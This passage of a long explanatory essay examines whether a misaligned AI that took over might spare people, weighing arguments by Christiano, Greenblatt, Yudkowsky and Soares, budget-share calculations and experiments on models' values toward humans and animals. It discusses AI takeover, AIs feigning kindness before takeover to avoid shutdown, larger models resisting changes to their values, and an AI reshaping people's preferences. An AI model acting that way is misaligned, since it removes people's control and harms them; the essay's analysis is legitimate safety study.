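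The budget-share formula shows how this could happen without any cut in the budget. Suppose the AI's faint concern extends to a close alternative that it likes better than existing people, perhaps people it has redesigned to suit its tastes. Let f be the share it spends on the alternative and m the value it gets from each unit of f relative to a unit of h, the share it spends on existing people. The part of its satisfaction that depends on people becomes w·ln(h + m·f). If m is greater than 1, the AI still spends the share w, but it spends all of it on the alternative and none on existing people, because the two are linear substitutes within the budget and each unit spent on the alternative gives it more value.

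Soares considered the reply that, if helping took few enough resources, one could do both. Humans who met a young alien civilisation could copy it, give one copy what it wanted and teach the other about friendship, but he doubted that they would. Greenblatt thinks an AI could plausibly respect the actual preferences of existing agents, as he thinks humans would if they met aliens who wanted to stay on their planet and not be turned into computers. Such an AI would not regard redesigned people as a substitute, and m would be close to zero. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any single preference would stay so separate from the others. They point out that even people who want to preserve nature might edit out the parasites.

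Impatience is a more serious obstacle to protecting people than the galaxies lost through delay. Greenblatt accepts that a small motivation would not be enough if the AI considered a month's delay a loss of much more than one part in a million. If each year of waiting reduces the value of everything the AI wants by a fraction r, a month reduces it by about r/12, so an r of only 0.0012% a year makes the monthly loss one part in a million. For the AI in the table, which would give up 100 trillionths for people, an r of just over a billionth a year would rule out a month's delay.

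Greenblatt replies that impatience would also make an AI less interested in a takeover and more open to deals. This works well for an AI that loses 10% of what it hopes to gain with each year of delay, but it doesn't help much with one that loses 0.0012%. That AI could spend ten years on a takeover and lose only about a hundredth of one per cent, so it would have almost as much reason to try as a perfectly patient one. After the takeover, it would still consider a month's delay too great a loss to accept for people it valued at a billionth of its resources.

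An AI could also behave impatiently without disliking delay itself. Greenblatt notes that several kinds of preference could have this effect. He considers the gift of a single star negligible, except for AIs that prefer resources close to Earth. An AI that cared only about the solar system would not mind losing distant galaxies by waiting, but it would have only one star, and Earth's daylight alone would use 450 trillionths of that star's output.

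In a race between AIs, even a short pause to protect people could make a slightly kind AI lose far more than it is willing to give up. Suppose that pausing for a day would shift 1% of all resources from that AI to its rivals. If it were willing to give up only a billionth of all resources, the loss would be ten million times its limit. The AI could offer its rivals resources to pause as well, but only if each could trust the others to keep the agreement.

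Christiano thinks conflict of this kind is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares replied that he doesn't particularly expect long fights over resources. He attributed the disagreement to their different views on how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If Soares is right, one AI would soon have no rivals, so it could spend a month on the shelters without losing anything to a competitor.

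Competition might also remove small preferences from AIs. In a LessWrong discussion of the debate, one user imagined many AIs building successors, where the ones best at seizing resources left the most descendants. Over enough generations, he thought, tiny amounts of caring were especially likely to disappear, unless the AIs learned to coordinate first. Greenblatt replied that an AI that cared about people could still do whatever it took to keep its power in the long run, so it wouldn't have to lose to AIs that didn't care.

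That argument works best for kindness that an AI can put off until it has won. People need shelter during the race, and Greenblatt accepts that this could be a problem. He thinks that in an all-out race with no coordination, an AI willing to devote only a millionth or a billionth of its resources to people might be unable to spare enough to save them. But he is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before their industry boiled the oceans.

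An AI with the right preference, enough patience and no rivals might still never get round to saving people. Greenblatt takes this possibility seriously because humans and their organisations are almost always bad at acting on very minor priorities that need very few resources, unless these are close to something they are already doing. Working out what to do and making someone responsible for it can take more effort than the task itself. He thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better placed to act on such priorities. He considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would be slightly motivated to keep people alive, know this, and never act on it.

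Another LessWrong user thought that taking people into account would be too much effort for an AI. He thought that even working out how much sunlight to leave them would probably use more resources than the sunlight was worth, and that having people around would complicate the AI's plans from then on. This seems doubtful for an AI that has a whole star to power its computers. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that several superintelligent AI guards for every human would use little energy compared with the human's own body. An AI with enough energy to run those guards would also have enough to plan around people.

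Delay is probably a bigger danger than the effort of protecting people. An AI can usually postpone a minor matter at almost no loss, and in the first weeks of an industrial expansion it would have many larger decisions to make. But people would die during those weeks if nobody protected them, so an AI that sensibly handled its priorities in order of size could get to this one too late.

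## Why an AI might care a little

An AI could be powerful and patient enough to save everyone without wanting to. Christiano's main reason for thinking it might want to, at least slightly, is that humans care a little about creatures much weaker than themselves.

### The argument from human kindness

Humans spend at least a millionth of their resources on weak creatures. Christiano gives this more weight than general arguments that kindness should be rare, because humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. Humans do kill cows, but he thinks they do it to get something else they want and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

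One example is stronger evidence than it may seem. Suppose someone thinks slight kindness is either common, occurring in half of all intelligent minds, or rare, occurring in one in a thousand. They think there is a 90% chance that it is rare, so they expect about 5% of minds to be kind. Then the first mind they meet is kind. This is 500 times as likely if kindness is common, so their probability that it is common rises from 10% to 98%, and their probability that the next mind will be kind rises to 49%.

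This calculation assumes that humans and AIs are draws from the same pool. Someone who gave that assumption only an even chance of being true would arrive at about 27% for an AI. Similarly, in Soares's restatement of Christiano's argument, someone who has seen kindness arise once might start at around 50% and lower this to 10% because of arguments about the peculiarities of human history, but not to 0.1%.

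Christiano also thinks a mind with messy values is more likely to have a trace of kindness. If a mind has n independent preferences, each with probability p of being kind, the chance that at least one of them is kind is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one possible preference in a thousand were kind, a mind with a thousand preferences would have a 63% chance of having at least one kind preference. If all its preferences had equal weight, each kind one would get a thousandth of its resources. If one possible preference in a trillion were kind, a mind with a trillion preferences would have the same 63% chance, and each kind one would get a trillionth of its resources.

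The formula assumes that the preferences are independent. An AI's preferences all come from the same training process, and if that process ruled out kindness, none of them would be kind, even if there were a trillion. Christiano himself says that a mind has more chances to be kind when its preferences are less correlated.

He adds that selection would hardly act against so faint a preference. But selection that weak could not create the preference either, so any trace of kindness would have to be a by-product of something that training affects more strongly. Nobody knows enough about how minds develop to say how often that happens. Christiano accepts that arguments about human peculiarities might bring the chance of a kind AI down to 50% or somewhat lower, but he thinks a figure near zero is unreasonable.

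### How much people spend on weak creatures

World output is now a little over $110 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is about $110 million. People spend far more than this on conserving nature. *Financing Nature* (2020), a report by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, and its partners, estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conserving biodiversity in 2019. That was around 0.15%, or 1,500 millionths, of that year's world output of about $88 trillion.

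Much of this money protects things that people use, including about $27 billion for natural infrastructure, such as the forests that keep a city's water clean. Philanthropists and conservation groups spent between $1.7 billion and $3.5 billion, which is still 20 to 40 millionths of world output. Even this money mostly goes to protecting species and habitats rather than giving animals what they want. For example, conservationists poison rats, which are also weak agents, to save seabirds on islands.

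Spending on animal welfare is closer to what Christiano means. The RSPCA, a charity that rescues and rehomes animals in England and Wales, spends well over £100 million a year, and most of the animals are of no use to its donors. That alone is more than a millionth of world output, so Christiano's figure seems safe even without counting what people do for nature for their own benefit.

But people also slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. Christiano's argument allows for this, because giving up meat would mean sacrificing far more than a millionth of what people have. Insects are a harder case for his argument. A builder wouldn't move a trench by even a metre to spare an ants' nest, and most people wouldn't think to ask. People seem to give the ants nothing because they don't notice them or don't think they have wishes that matter. An AI would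 almost certainly notice people, but it might not think their wishes matter.

The one-millionth figure is also a total for humanity, and much of it comes from a minority of people who care a great deal about animals. We therefore can't infer much from it about what a typical person would do with absolute power.

### Was human kindness an accident?

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans became kind through a series of accidents that an AI's training will not repeat. In their account, early humans needed to predict who in the tribe was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but these humans had brains much like one another's, so they evolved to simulate others using their own. People feel some of what they simulate, which is why they wince when they see someone else drop a rock on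 a toe. An AI has no human body or brain to reuse, so it has to learn a model of people from scratch.

Yudkowsky and Soares think other accidents spread this sympathy more widely. Humans formed families and alliances before they were clever enough to calculate who was related to them or who would return a favour, so evolution gave them warm feelings that also extend to strangers. Culture widened these feelings further. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that God made all human beings played an important part in ending most slavery. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think kindness is far less likely to appear in an AI. The related page *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* adds that early humans had only a limited ability to deceive each other, which may have made real goodwill useful.

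Soares has also argued that kindness helped human ancestors attract allies, but that an agent can do this in other ways. It can build a record of honesty or make its reasoning easy for others to inspect, without adopting any of their goals.

Christiano thinks human kindness looks less exceptional if it has a long list of causes. If ten separate causes each made humans a little kinder, another species or an AI would probably have a different set of causes with the same effect. Suppose the ten causes are independent and each typically varies by as much as its average size. Their total would typically vary by only about a third of its average, because high and low values partly cancel out, so a mind with almost no kindness would be unusual.

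This argument works only if each cause makes kindness more likely even without the others. If kindness required all ten, and each had an even chance of occurring, only one species in 1,024 would be kind. Yudkowsky and Soares describe something closer to a chain, in which culture builds on tribal feelings, which build on the empathy shortcut. The example of the Jains of India suggests that the later steps are less essential than Yudkowsky and Soares imply. Jains have tried to avoid harming even insects for more than two thousand years, and they didn't get the idea from Christianity. But they have the same kind of brain as everyone else, so their example can't show whether kindness would arise without the empathy shortcut. Christiano's argument seems stronger for the cultural causes than for the empathy shortcut.

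Another objection is that people ask whether AIs will be kind only because humans are kind, and that every species might assume its own quirks are common. Christiano agrees that this would be a mistake about art, because humans would ask whether AIs like art only because humans do. But he argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would kill it, whether or not the species was itself kind. Soares accepts this reply more readily for an AI that grants wishes within a budget than for one that does right by people in a way they would find reasonable.

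Christiano does find one argument for a difference between humans and AIs compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings before humans were very intelligent. If it had kept selecting them for reproductive success after they could calculate whom to help to that end, it might eventually have removed kindness to strangers that doesn't help them reproduce. Developers, by contrast, keep training AIs as they become more capable. Christiano replies that this would remove kindness only if being kind put the AI at a disadvantage in training, though he agrees that long enough training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would remove it.

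Some training probably does penalize kindness. An AI rewarded only for finishing a task quickly loses a little reward each time it stops to avoid harming a bystander. This would teach it not to give up 1% of its reward for others, but it might never have to decide whether to give up a billionth. Training away its willingness to make large sacrifices would also remove its willingness to make tiny ones if both came from the same general concern for others, but the latter could survive unnoticed if they came from separate habits.

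### Reflection and the limits of the in-group

An AI that starts out slightly kind might lose that kindness by reflecting on it. Soares imagines an AI that is kind only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. If it noticed this inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to people it can't see, or it could abandon it. He expects small differences in how an AI resolves such conflicts to make a large difference to what it finally values. In a footnote in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky write that even if a young AI wanted to do what people mean, they mostly wouldn't expect this to last once it began to reflect and modify itself.

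One LessWrong user compared respect for the preferences of existing weak agents to the worship of gods. Someone from an earlier age might find it strange that people now do nothing for the gods, but people today don't feel they have become less generous, because they no longer think the idea of gods describes anything real. He expected that the concepts "agent", "preference" and "existing" might look just as confused to a much more intelligent mind. He also thought that after enough reflection he might stop giving special consideration to beings that happen to be alive already.

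Christiano doubts that humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had more time to think. Another commenter argued that an AI with any kindness at all would foresee the risk of losing it and steer its own development to stay kind. This is convincing for a mind that cares a lot about kindness, but if kindness makes up only a trillionth of what an AI cares about, it will have only about that much influence over how the AI revises its values. The AI would gain almost nothing by finding and deleting so small a preference, but it might still lose it while tidying up something else. Whether any kindness survives could depend on how thoroughly the AI reorganises its own mind.

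Other critics think Christiano exaggerates how kind humans are. One commenter pointed out that humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and that millions of ordinary people followed each of them. People often show no kindness to those they regard as outside their own group, so a slightly kind AI might not extend its kindness to humans. The same commenter asked how hungry someone's children would have to be before they would kill a dog for meat, and noted that a sufficiently advanced agent could use all available energy to make more descendants.

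The massacres are weaker evidence here than they seem, because people who commit genocide usually see their victims as enemies or a threat, while the people in this case can no longer harm the AI. The dog example involves scarcity, whereas sparing people would take a tiny share of the AI's resources. But the commenter is right that kindness on average doesn't protect a group that the AI leaves out altogether, since a mind can be generous to its own kind and give nothing to ants.

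### What training might contribute

AI training differs from human evolution in ways that could make kindness more likely. Christiano notes that developers train AIs to imitate humans, who are fairly kind, and that people strongly expect AIs to be kind, or at least to appear so. Being kind to humans is also a very good strategy during training. Yudkowsky expects these pressures to give AIs drives that they will satisfy in ways that defeat the drives' original purpose, as humans do when they use ice cream and condoms to satisfy evolved desires for sugar and sex. Christiano finds this inconsistent because Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to pressures that seem weaker, yet that kindness survived in circumstances very different from those in which it evolved.

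Yudkowsky and Soares don't think good behaviour in training is much evidence of what an AI will want when it can do almost anything. In the supplement to their book, they write that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not therefore 95% nice, because it could have many different reasons for acting that way. They agree that the idea of free people getting what they want appears in the text AIs learn from. But they think the human habit of coming to care a little about all sorts of ideas is probably a quirk of our tribal ancestry. An AI that picked up preferences from everything it read would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven, unless something inclined it towards the things people speak of fondly.

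The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a more hopeful view in a 2025 essay, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Current AIs first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they understand ideas such as helpfulness and honesty long before developers finish shaping their goals. By contrast, evolution couldn't make humans care directly about passing on their genes, because until recently no human had the concept of genetic fitness. An AI can understand kindness without wanting to be kind, but Carlsmith thinks that learning the concept so early makes kindness more likely to become part of the AI's motivation.

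Carlsmith also thinks that anyone who learns from AIs' failures should learn from their successes, including the many cases where they behave well in situations unlike their training. He objects that some people treat episodes of strange and hostile behaviour, such as those of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat the rarity of such episodes as a sign that it is easy. He still finds it plausible that the motives of AIs built with current methods are, and will remain, strange.

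Carlsmith thinks an AI with strange motives could still be safe, because safety requires it to follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, not to have exactly the right vision of the future. A person with a firm rule against lying similarly refuses to lie even when lying would benefit them. He compares such an AI to image-recognition software, which can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes that no human would make.

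This part of his argument offers little comfort once an AI has taken over, because such an AI did not refuse power. Carlsmith also accepts that if an AI intensely pursued slightly wrong long-term goals, the result would be roughly worthless by human standards, unless the AI also gave some real weight to something exactly right. His point about concepts is more useful. An AI that learned from human writing would understand very well what people want, so if it had a trace of concern for them, ignorance wouldn't stop it from acting on that concern.

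### Experiments on present models

Researchers have tested whether language models value human and animal lives, and how much they will give up for them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They put each pair to the model in both orders and then assigned every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that the probability of the model choosing x over y was as close as possible to

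Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sets of three that the researchers sampled.

The researchers also worked out how models trade some lives against others. They had models choose between different numbers of different goods and fitted the value of N units of each good X to the curve

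U(N) = a ln N + b,

where a and b are constants for that good. On this measure GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and it ranked other AIs above some humans. If asked directly, the researchers note, the same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's.

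GPT-4o clearly prefers people to be alive, so it passes the weakest test of kindness. The logarithmic curve is also mildly encouraging, because it has the diminishing returns that lead an AI with a budget share to spend something on people. But the curve describes how a model chooses between short descriptions, and the model gives up nothing by picking one. The curve also doesn't show how many lives the model would trade for a galaxy.

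Two other results bear on Christiano's argument. More capable models had more similar values, which *Utility Engineering* attributes mainly to their learning from overlapping text. If this continues, AIs from different companies may offer fewer independent chances of kindness than their number suggests. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their values. The researchers consider this a danger, since people may need to correct an AI, but an AI that resists changes to its values might also keep a small kind one. However, when the researchers used simple retraining on a smaller model, its agreement with the majority of a simulated citizens' assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, so at least some of these preferences are easy to overwrite.

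Two experiments examine models' actions towards animals rather than their stated preferences. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models play a game in which each model drove two tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped and the model chose whether to drive over it, using no extra fuel, or go around it, usually using 2 units. Each tractor started with about 200 units, and none ran out. The models almost always avoided rocks, which damage the tractor, so they could use the controls.

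In one version of the instructions, the crew's score includes whether the model behaves as a moral agent, without any mention of animals. The other version leaves morality out. For eight of the models, the researchers could compare the two:

| Model | Animals driven over when morality counts | Animals driven over when morality isn't mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
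| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Only the first six models reason before they answer, and reasoning made a large difference. With reasoning off, Haiku 4.5 drove over 94.3% of the animals even when the instructions included morality. With reasoning on and the moral instruction included, it said "a genuinely moral agent" would choose the detour. Without that instruction, it called a pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free."

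The amount of fuel a detour took affected some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 5 hit 17% of animals when a detour took 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it took 8, as one would expect from a model that weighed the animal's life against the fuel. Terra still spared about 95% of them when the detour took the most fuel, which looks more like following a rule. Its messages to the rest of its crew rarely mentioned the animals' own good, and most described going around livestock as policy.

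These detours use too much fuel to reveal the sort of kindness Christiano has in mind. Two units of fuel is about 1% of the tank, and a model that refuses to give up 1% might still give up a billionth. More worryingly, some models drove over animals even when going around them took no extra fuel, which happened in about 22% of cases. An agent with any preference for the animal's survival should take such a detour. The models may just have been careless, but an AI that is careless about people could kill them too.

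Small changes to the instructions also had a large effect. Brazilek and colleagues found that adding four lines about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised the share of animals Sonnet 5 drove over from 3% to about 18%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 4% to 39%. Padding of the same length without rules had no such effect on Gemini. When the researchers told Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, both drove over fewer than 1%.

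*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents. A customer asks for an exciting experience in a particular city without mentioning animals, and the model books one from a list of six to eight. An agent choosing at random would avoid experiences that exploit animals 65% of the time on average. No model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 only 19%. When the instructions described the travel company as one that cares about people, animals and places, the models' rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

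The researchers deliberately made the harmful option the best match for what the customer asked for, so scoring below chance doesn't mean that the models wanted to harm animals. The results also varied widely by activity. Models avoided harm in 83% of cases when the harmful choice was swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but in only 1% when it was a marine park in Orlando. They tended to do better when an activity's effects on animals had received more attention in searches, news articles and Wikipedia. If models learn from human writing which beings deserve concern, people may fare much better than animals, because people condemn killing humans in writing far more often than they condemn marine parks.

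The two animal tests give different results about which models are kind. Of the four models that took both, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the travel-booking test and lowest on the tractor-driving test. The tests measure different things, since one gives the model an explicit choice about an animal's life and the other depends on the model noticing the harm. Results from both suggest that a model's regard for animals depends heavily on the instructions people give it. After a takeover, nobody would be writing instructions for the AI, so its behaviour would depend on whatever preferences it had without them.

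These experiments also can't show whether a preference would survive long reflection. Each decision in the farm game goes to a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of earlier decisions, can think for at most a few pages, and can't change its own values. An AI that had taken over could spend years examining its preferences and rewriting itself. Before taking over, it would also have had a reason to behave kindly, because people are more likely to shut down or retrain an AI that seems not to care about them.

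A takeover would be evidence about how much the AI cared about people. An AI that strongly wanted people to get what they want would be less likely to take power from them, so the AIs that take over will tend to be those that training made least kind. But if an AI cared only enough to devote a trillionth of its resources to people, that preference would hardly ever stop it from taking over, so a takeover is much weaker evidence against a preference that small.

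## What a slight care could be aimed at

How strongly an AI cares about people is separate from what it wants for them. In the budget-share formula, the weight w determines what share of its resources the AI devotes to people, but not whether it uses that share to grant their wishes, keep them sedated, or breed a few hundred of them for display. A much stronger preference for something slightly different from the right thing might do people no good, even if a very faint preference for the right thing might save everyone.

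People's attitudes to animals vary in the same way. A commenter on Soares's 2023 post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* loathes factory farming and would spend a large fraction of their resources to end it. The commenter likes chickens and wishes them well, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. Many conservationists, by contrast, care more about the species than about any one animal. With enough power, the commenter might let chickens die out painlessly, and a conservationist might keep a small flock in an enclosure for ever.

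### Seven kinds of care for one person

Suppose the AI turns its attention to Ruth, a 52-year-old nurse. She has smoked since she was 20 and has said for years that she wants to stop. She hasn't spoken to her brother since they fell out at their mother's funeral.

| What the AI cares about | What it does for Ruth | Is she alive a year later? |
|---|---|---|
| Her momentary wishes | Gives her a cigarette at every craving, and hurts her brother if she wishes it in a temper | Probably |
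| What she says she wants | Takes her cigarettes away | Probably |
| What she actually chooses | Keeps her supplied with cigarettes, since she has bought them for 32 years | Probably |
| Her extrapolated volition | Works out what she would want if she knew more and thought longer, perhaps an end to the craving and a talk with her brother | Probably |
| Her felt pleasure | Stimulates her brain so that she feels wonderful whatever happens | Her body may be |
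| The existence of humans | Keeps some people alive, who need not include her | Only by luck |
| Her being left alone | Protects her surroundings, and lets her die years later of a cancer it could have cured | Probably |

Even a single row of the table can contain a conflict. Ruth says on Monday that she wants to stop smoking, then says at 2 a.m. on Tuesday that she wants a cigarette. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to disregard this and help her order some. An AI that wants to do what Alice says has to decide which of these instructions to follow.

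What the AI cares about also affects how much it has to give up. If it only wants humans to exist, it could shelter a few thousand of them, perhaps within hours, and a trillionth of its resources would be enough to make up for the delay. Leaving Ruth alone means preserving Earth, which Greenblatt estimates could take up to 600 trillionths. An AI with only a trillionth to give might therefore want to leave people alone but not have enough to do it.

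An AI's faint preferences about people could also be harmful. Another commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of other human-like preferences, such as for its enemies' suffering or for arbitrary power over others. This commenter might prefer that a misaligned AI simply kill everyone. Christiano had left such preferences out of his argument. But if a mind with many messy preferences has many chances to be kind, it also has many chances to be cruel, so the argument alone can't show that people would be better off.

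### Who counts

An AI that cares about weak agents has to decide which beings are weak agents. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that decides all life forms count nearly equally as people, and so builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny roundworms that are the most numerous animals.

The world's soil holds about 4 × 10²⁰ nematodes, or some 50 billion for every person. If the AI divided a trillionth of its resources equally among them and us, humanity would get about 2 × 10⁻²³ of the total. That is between a fiftieth of a star and two stars, by Ord's estimates of the number of stars within reach, and it would still feed everyone many times over. People would be in more danger in the first weeks after the takeover, because an AI that gave each nematode and each person equal weight would put saving topsoil ahead of saving cities.

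Humans draw such lines too. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a very advanced AI, if people could align it reliably, should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, so far as they would agree. In an essay on how to treat agents with different values, Carlsmith asks why only humans should be included. Yudkowsky's reasons for consulting all of humanity, and not only the programmers, include fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith thinks these reasons plausibly also apply to AIs with very different values, if the world already contains them and they matter morally.

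The same reasoning could work against people after a takeover. The ruling AI's computers might run trillions of weaker AIs, each with its own preferences. If the ruling AI were fair to all of them, humans would be a tiny minority of the weak agents it cared about.

### Why Soares thinks the target is narrow

In his 2023 reply to Christiano, Soares argues that the phrase "satisfying the preferences of weak agents" leaves a great deal open, including what counts as an agent, which of its preferences matter, and how far a helper may influence the agent's development. He thinks humans fill in these details one way and an AI would probably fill them in another. Only a few of the possible ways turn out well for people, so he concludes that an AI could care about people's preferences and still treat them in a way that hardly differs from killing them. He accepts that the AI could work out which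 answer people would consider right, but thinks it would have no particular reason to prefer that answer to the others.

One of his cases is an AI that devotes a trillionth of its resources to granting people whatever they wish for. Only the most careful and conscientious people use their wishes in ways that leave them alive and well. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version without safeguards, in which humanity ends the first time someone wishes for its destruction. This would happen soon. If one person in a billion would make such a wish, the chance that at least one of 8 billion people would is about 99.97%.

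But nearly everyone else wishes to live, and an AI that weighed people's wishes against each other would refuse. The example therefore requires an AI that grants each wish as it comes. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an AI that keeps people apart so that they can't kill each other and gives each of them a limited amount of energy for wishes. In this version, all but the most cautious and thoughtful people still ruin their own minds or lives. It is harder to dismiss because one person's wishes don't conflict with anyone else's. For example, Ruth could wish never to feel grief again, and the AI might grant the wish exactly as she stated it.

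Soares also asks whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. A baby wants milk, warmth and someone to hold it. If the baby grows up, those preferences disappear, and the ones that replace them depend partly on how the AI raises it. If the AI stops the baby from ageing, it can stay warm and fed for ever. Extrapolating the baby's volition hardly helps, because a baby who knew more and had thought for longer would be an adult, and the AI would have to choose which of many possible adults. Parents rarely notice the problem because they take it for granted that children should grow up. About 250 babies are born every minute, so an AI that looked after humanity would soon have to make this choice.

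The supplement adds several examples in which the AI treats adults badly while serving some version of their preferences. It might build a small habitable world and satisfy all of people's apparent wishes, including spiteful and vengeful ones they might have outgrown. It might govern for ever by the values of the 2020s, or let people change but steer the changes towards its own odd tastes. Yudkowsky and Soares present these as examples, not predictions. They think people rarely imagine such outcomes because they normally deal with other humans, who share most of their values without having to mention it.

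The examples are good evidence that few forms of caring lead to a good future, but much weaker evidence that most forms lead to death. In most of them people are still alive, or at least running as uploads. The exceptions are the careless wish-granter and possibly the nematode paradise. The table about Ruth shows the same pattern. One LessWrong user made this objection to Soares. The wish not to die is so simple and deep-seated that almost any measure of what people want should include it.

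A large number of bad possibilities also doesn't make a bad outcome likely. Suppose caring well depends on five details, and an AI has an even chance of getting each one right. If the details are independent, it gets all five right about 3% of the time. With a 90% chance for each, it gets all five right about 59% of the time. But if the AI has learned the ordinary idea of helping someone as a single concept, it needs to get only that concept right. Soares describes many details, but he doesn't show that an AI would learn them separately.

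*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that people constantly simulate what others want, and that it often feels good to do what the simulation suggests would please someone, even a stranger. The post proposes that this kind of niceness is a natural kind, a category that exists independently of how people classify things. It argues that an AI that follows instructions well must already simulate human preferences, so it would need only a small addition to value fulfilling them.

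A commenter on *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* replied that an advanced AI would also have a clear concept of not killing everyone, and one could equally say that it needs only a small addition to value that. This is a weakness in the post's argument, because making that small addition is the whole unsolved problem. But the post may still be right that an AI would acquire the details together. If so, an AI that cared about people's preferences at all would be fairly likely to care about them in a recognisable way.

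Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. They write that developers wouldn't have to list every human desire and give each a weight, because an AI could in principle have a goal that points at humanity and at what humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. They think this still requires the right notions of "humanity" and "trying to do", and that present training methods are far too crude to instil them. Such a goal is a smaller target than "caring about people" but much simpler than the full contents of human values.

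### Asking people what they want

Christiano thinks Soares makes helping sound much harder than it is. In his view, someone who is trying to help some creatures will try something else if the creatures really dislike the help. He grants that some utilitarians might, without reflection, "help" humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he thinks most people would ask the beneficiaries, learn that they didn't want this, and not do it.

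Christiano illustrates this with a weak alien species that can communicate clearly and is waiting for humans to arrive. One alien hopes that the humans, who gain nothing by killing them and seem to care a little about being nice, will let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is sure the humans will have strong opinions about alien society and transform it in a way about as bad as murder. Christiano sides with the hopeful alien, because people who try to respect someone's preferences usually also respect their autonomy and what they want here and now. In his view, a helper doesn't need anything as elaborate as extrapolated volition to avoid killing everyone. Ruth needs no philosophical preparation to say whether she wants to live.

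Soares replied that he was picturing creatures whose preferences aren't very consistent, not creatures who disliked the help. They agree to every step but end up somewhere they would have refused to go if anyone had worked out their extrapolated volition beforehand. For example, an AI might ask Ruth before each change, and she might agree to lose her craving for cigarettes, then her grief, then her anger at her brother, and then her boredom on quiet evenings. After a hundred such changes, she might be placid and perfectly satisfied, with no wish to see anyone.

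Soares also thinks it is easy to wreck people by giving them power before they are wise. He writes that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some might commit to them permanently if they could. Such a teenager would be delighted to do so, so Christiano's helper would have no objection to respond to.

Carroll and colleagues model this problem mathematically. They use θ for a person's state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for how that person would rate an action while in that state. The AI's actions can change θ. In one example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100.

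An AI might try to satisfy Bob's preferences as they develop, rating each step by the state of mind he is in at the time. Over T steps it maximises

R_θ₀(0) + R_θ₁(1) + … + R_θ₍T₋₁₎(T − 1),

where the number in brackets is the step and θ₀, θ₁ and so on are Bob's successive states of mind. If doing nothing scores zero, three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI converts him. It can truthfully report that Bob is now very satisfied.

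Honouring Bob's initial preferences means replacing every θ in the sum with θ₀. The AI then leaves him alone, which seems right. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI began, it would keep him one for ever, converting him back even if he came to his senses by chance.

An AI that acts on people's initial preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that honours this ambition pushes him into poetry. He finds that he hates it and rates every further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

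An AI that served Ruth's preferences as they stood on the day of the takeover would protect her from being remade, but it might also hold her to opinions she would have given up by the age of 60. An AI that served her preferences as they developed would let her grow, but it would have a reason to make her easier to please. A commenter on *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* pointed out that, while weak, either AI would look the same as a truly nice one, because it couldn't yet do much to change what people want or to stop them changing. Training might therefore reward all three kinds of AI equally.

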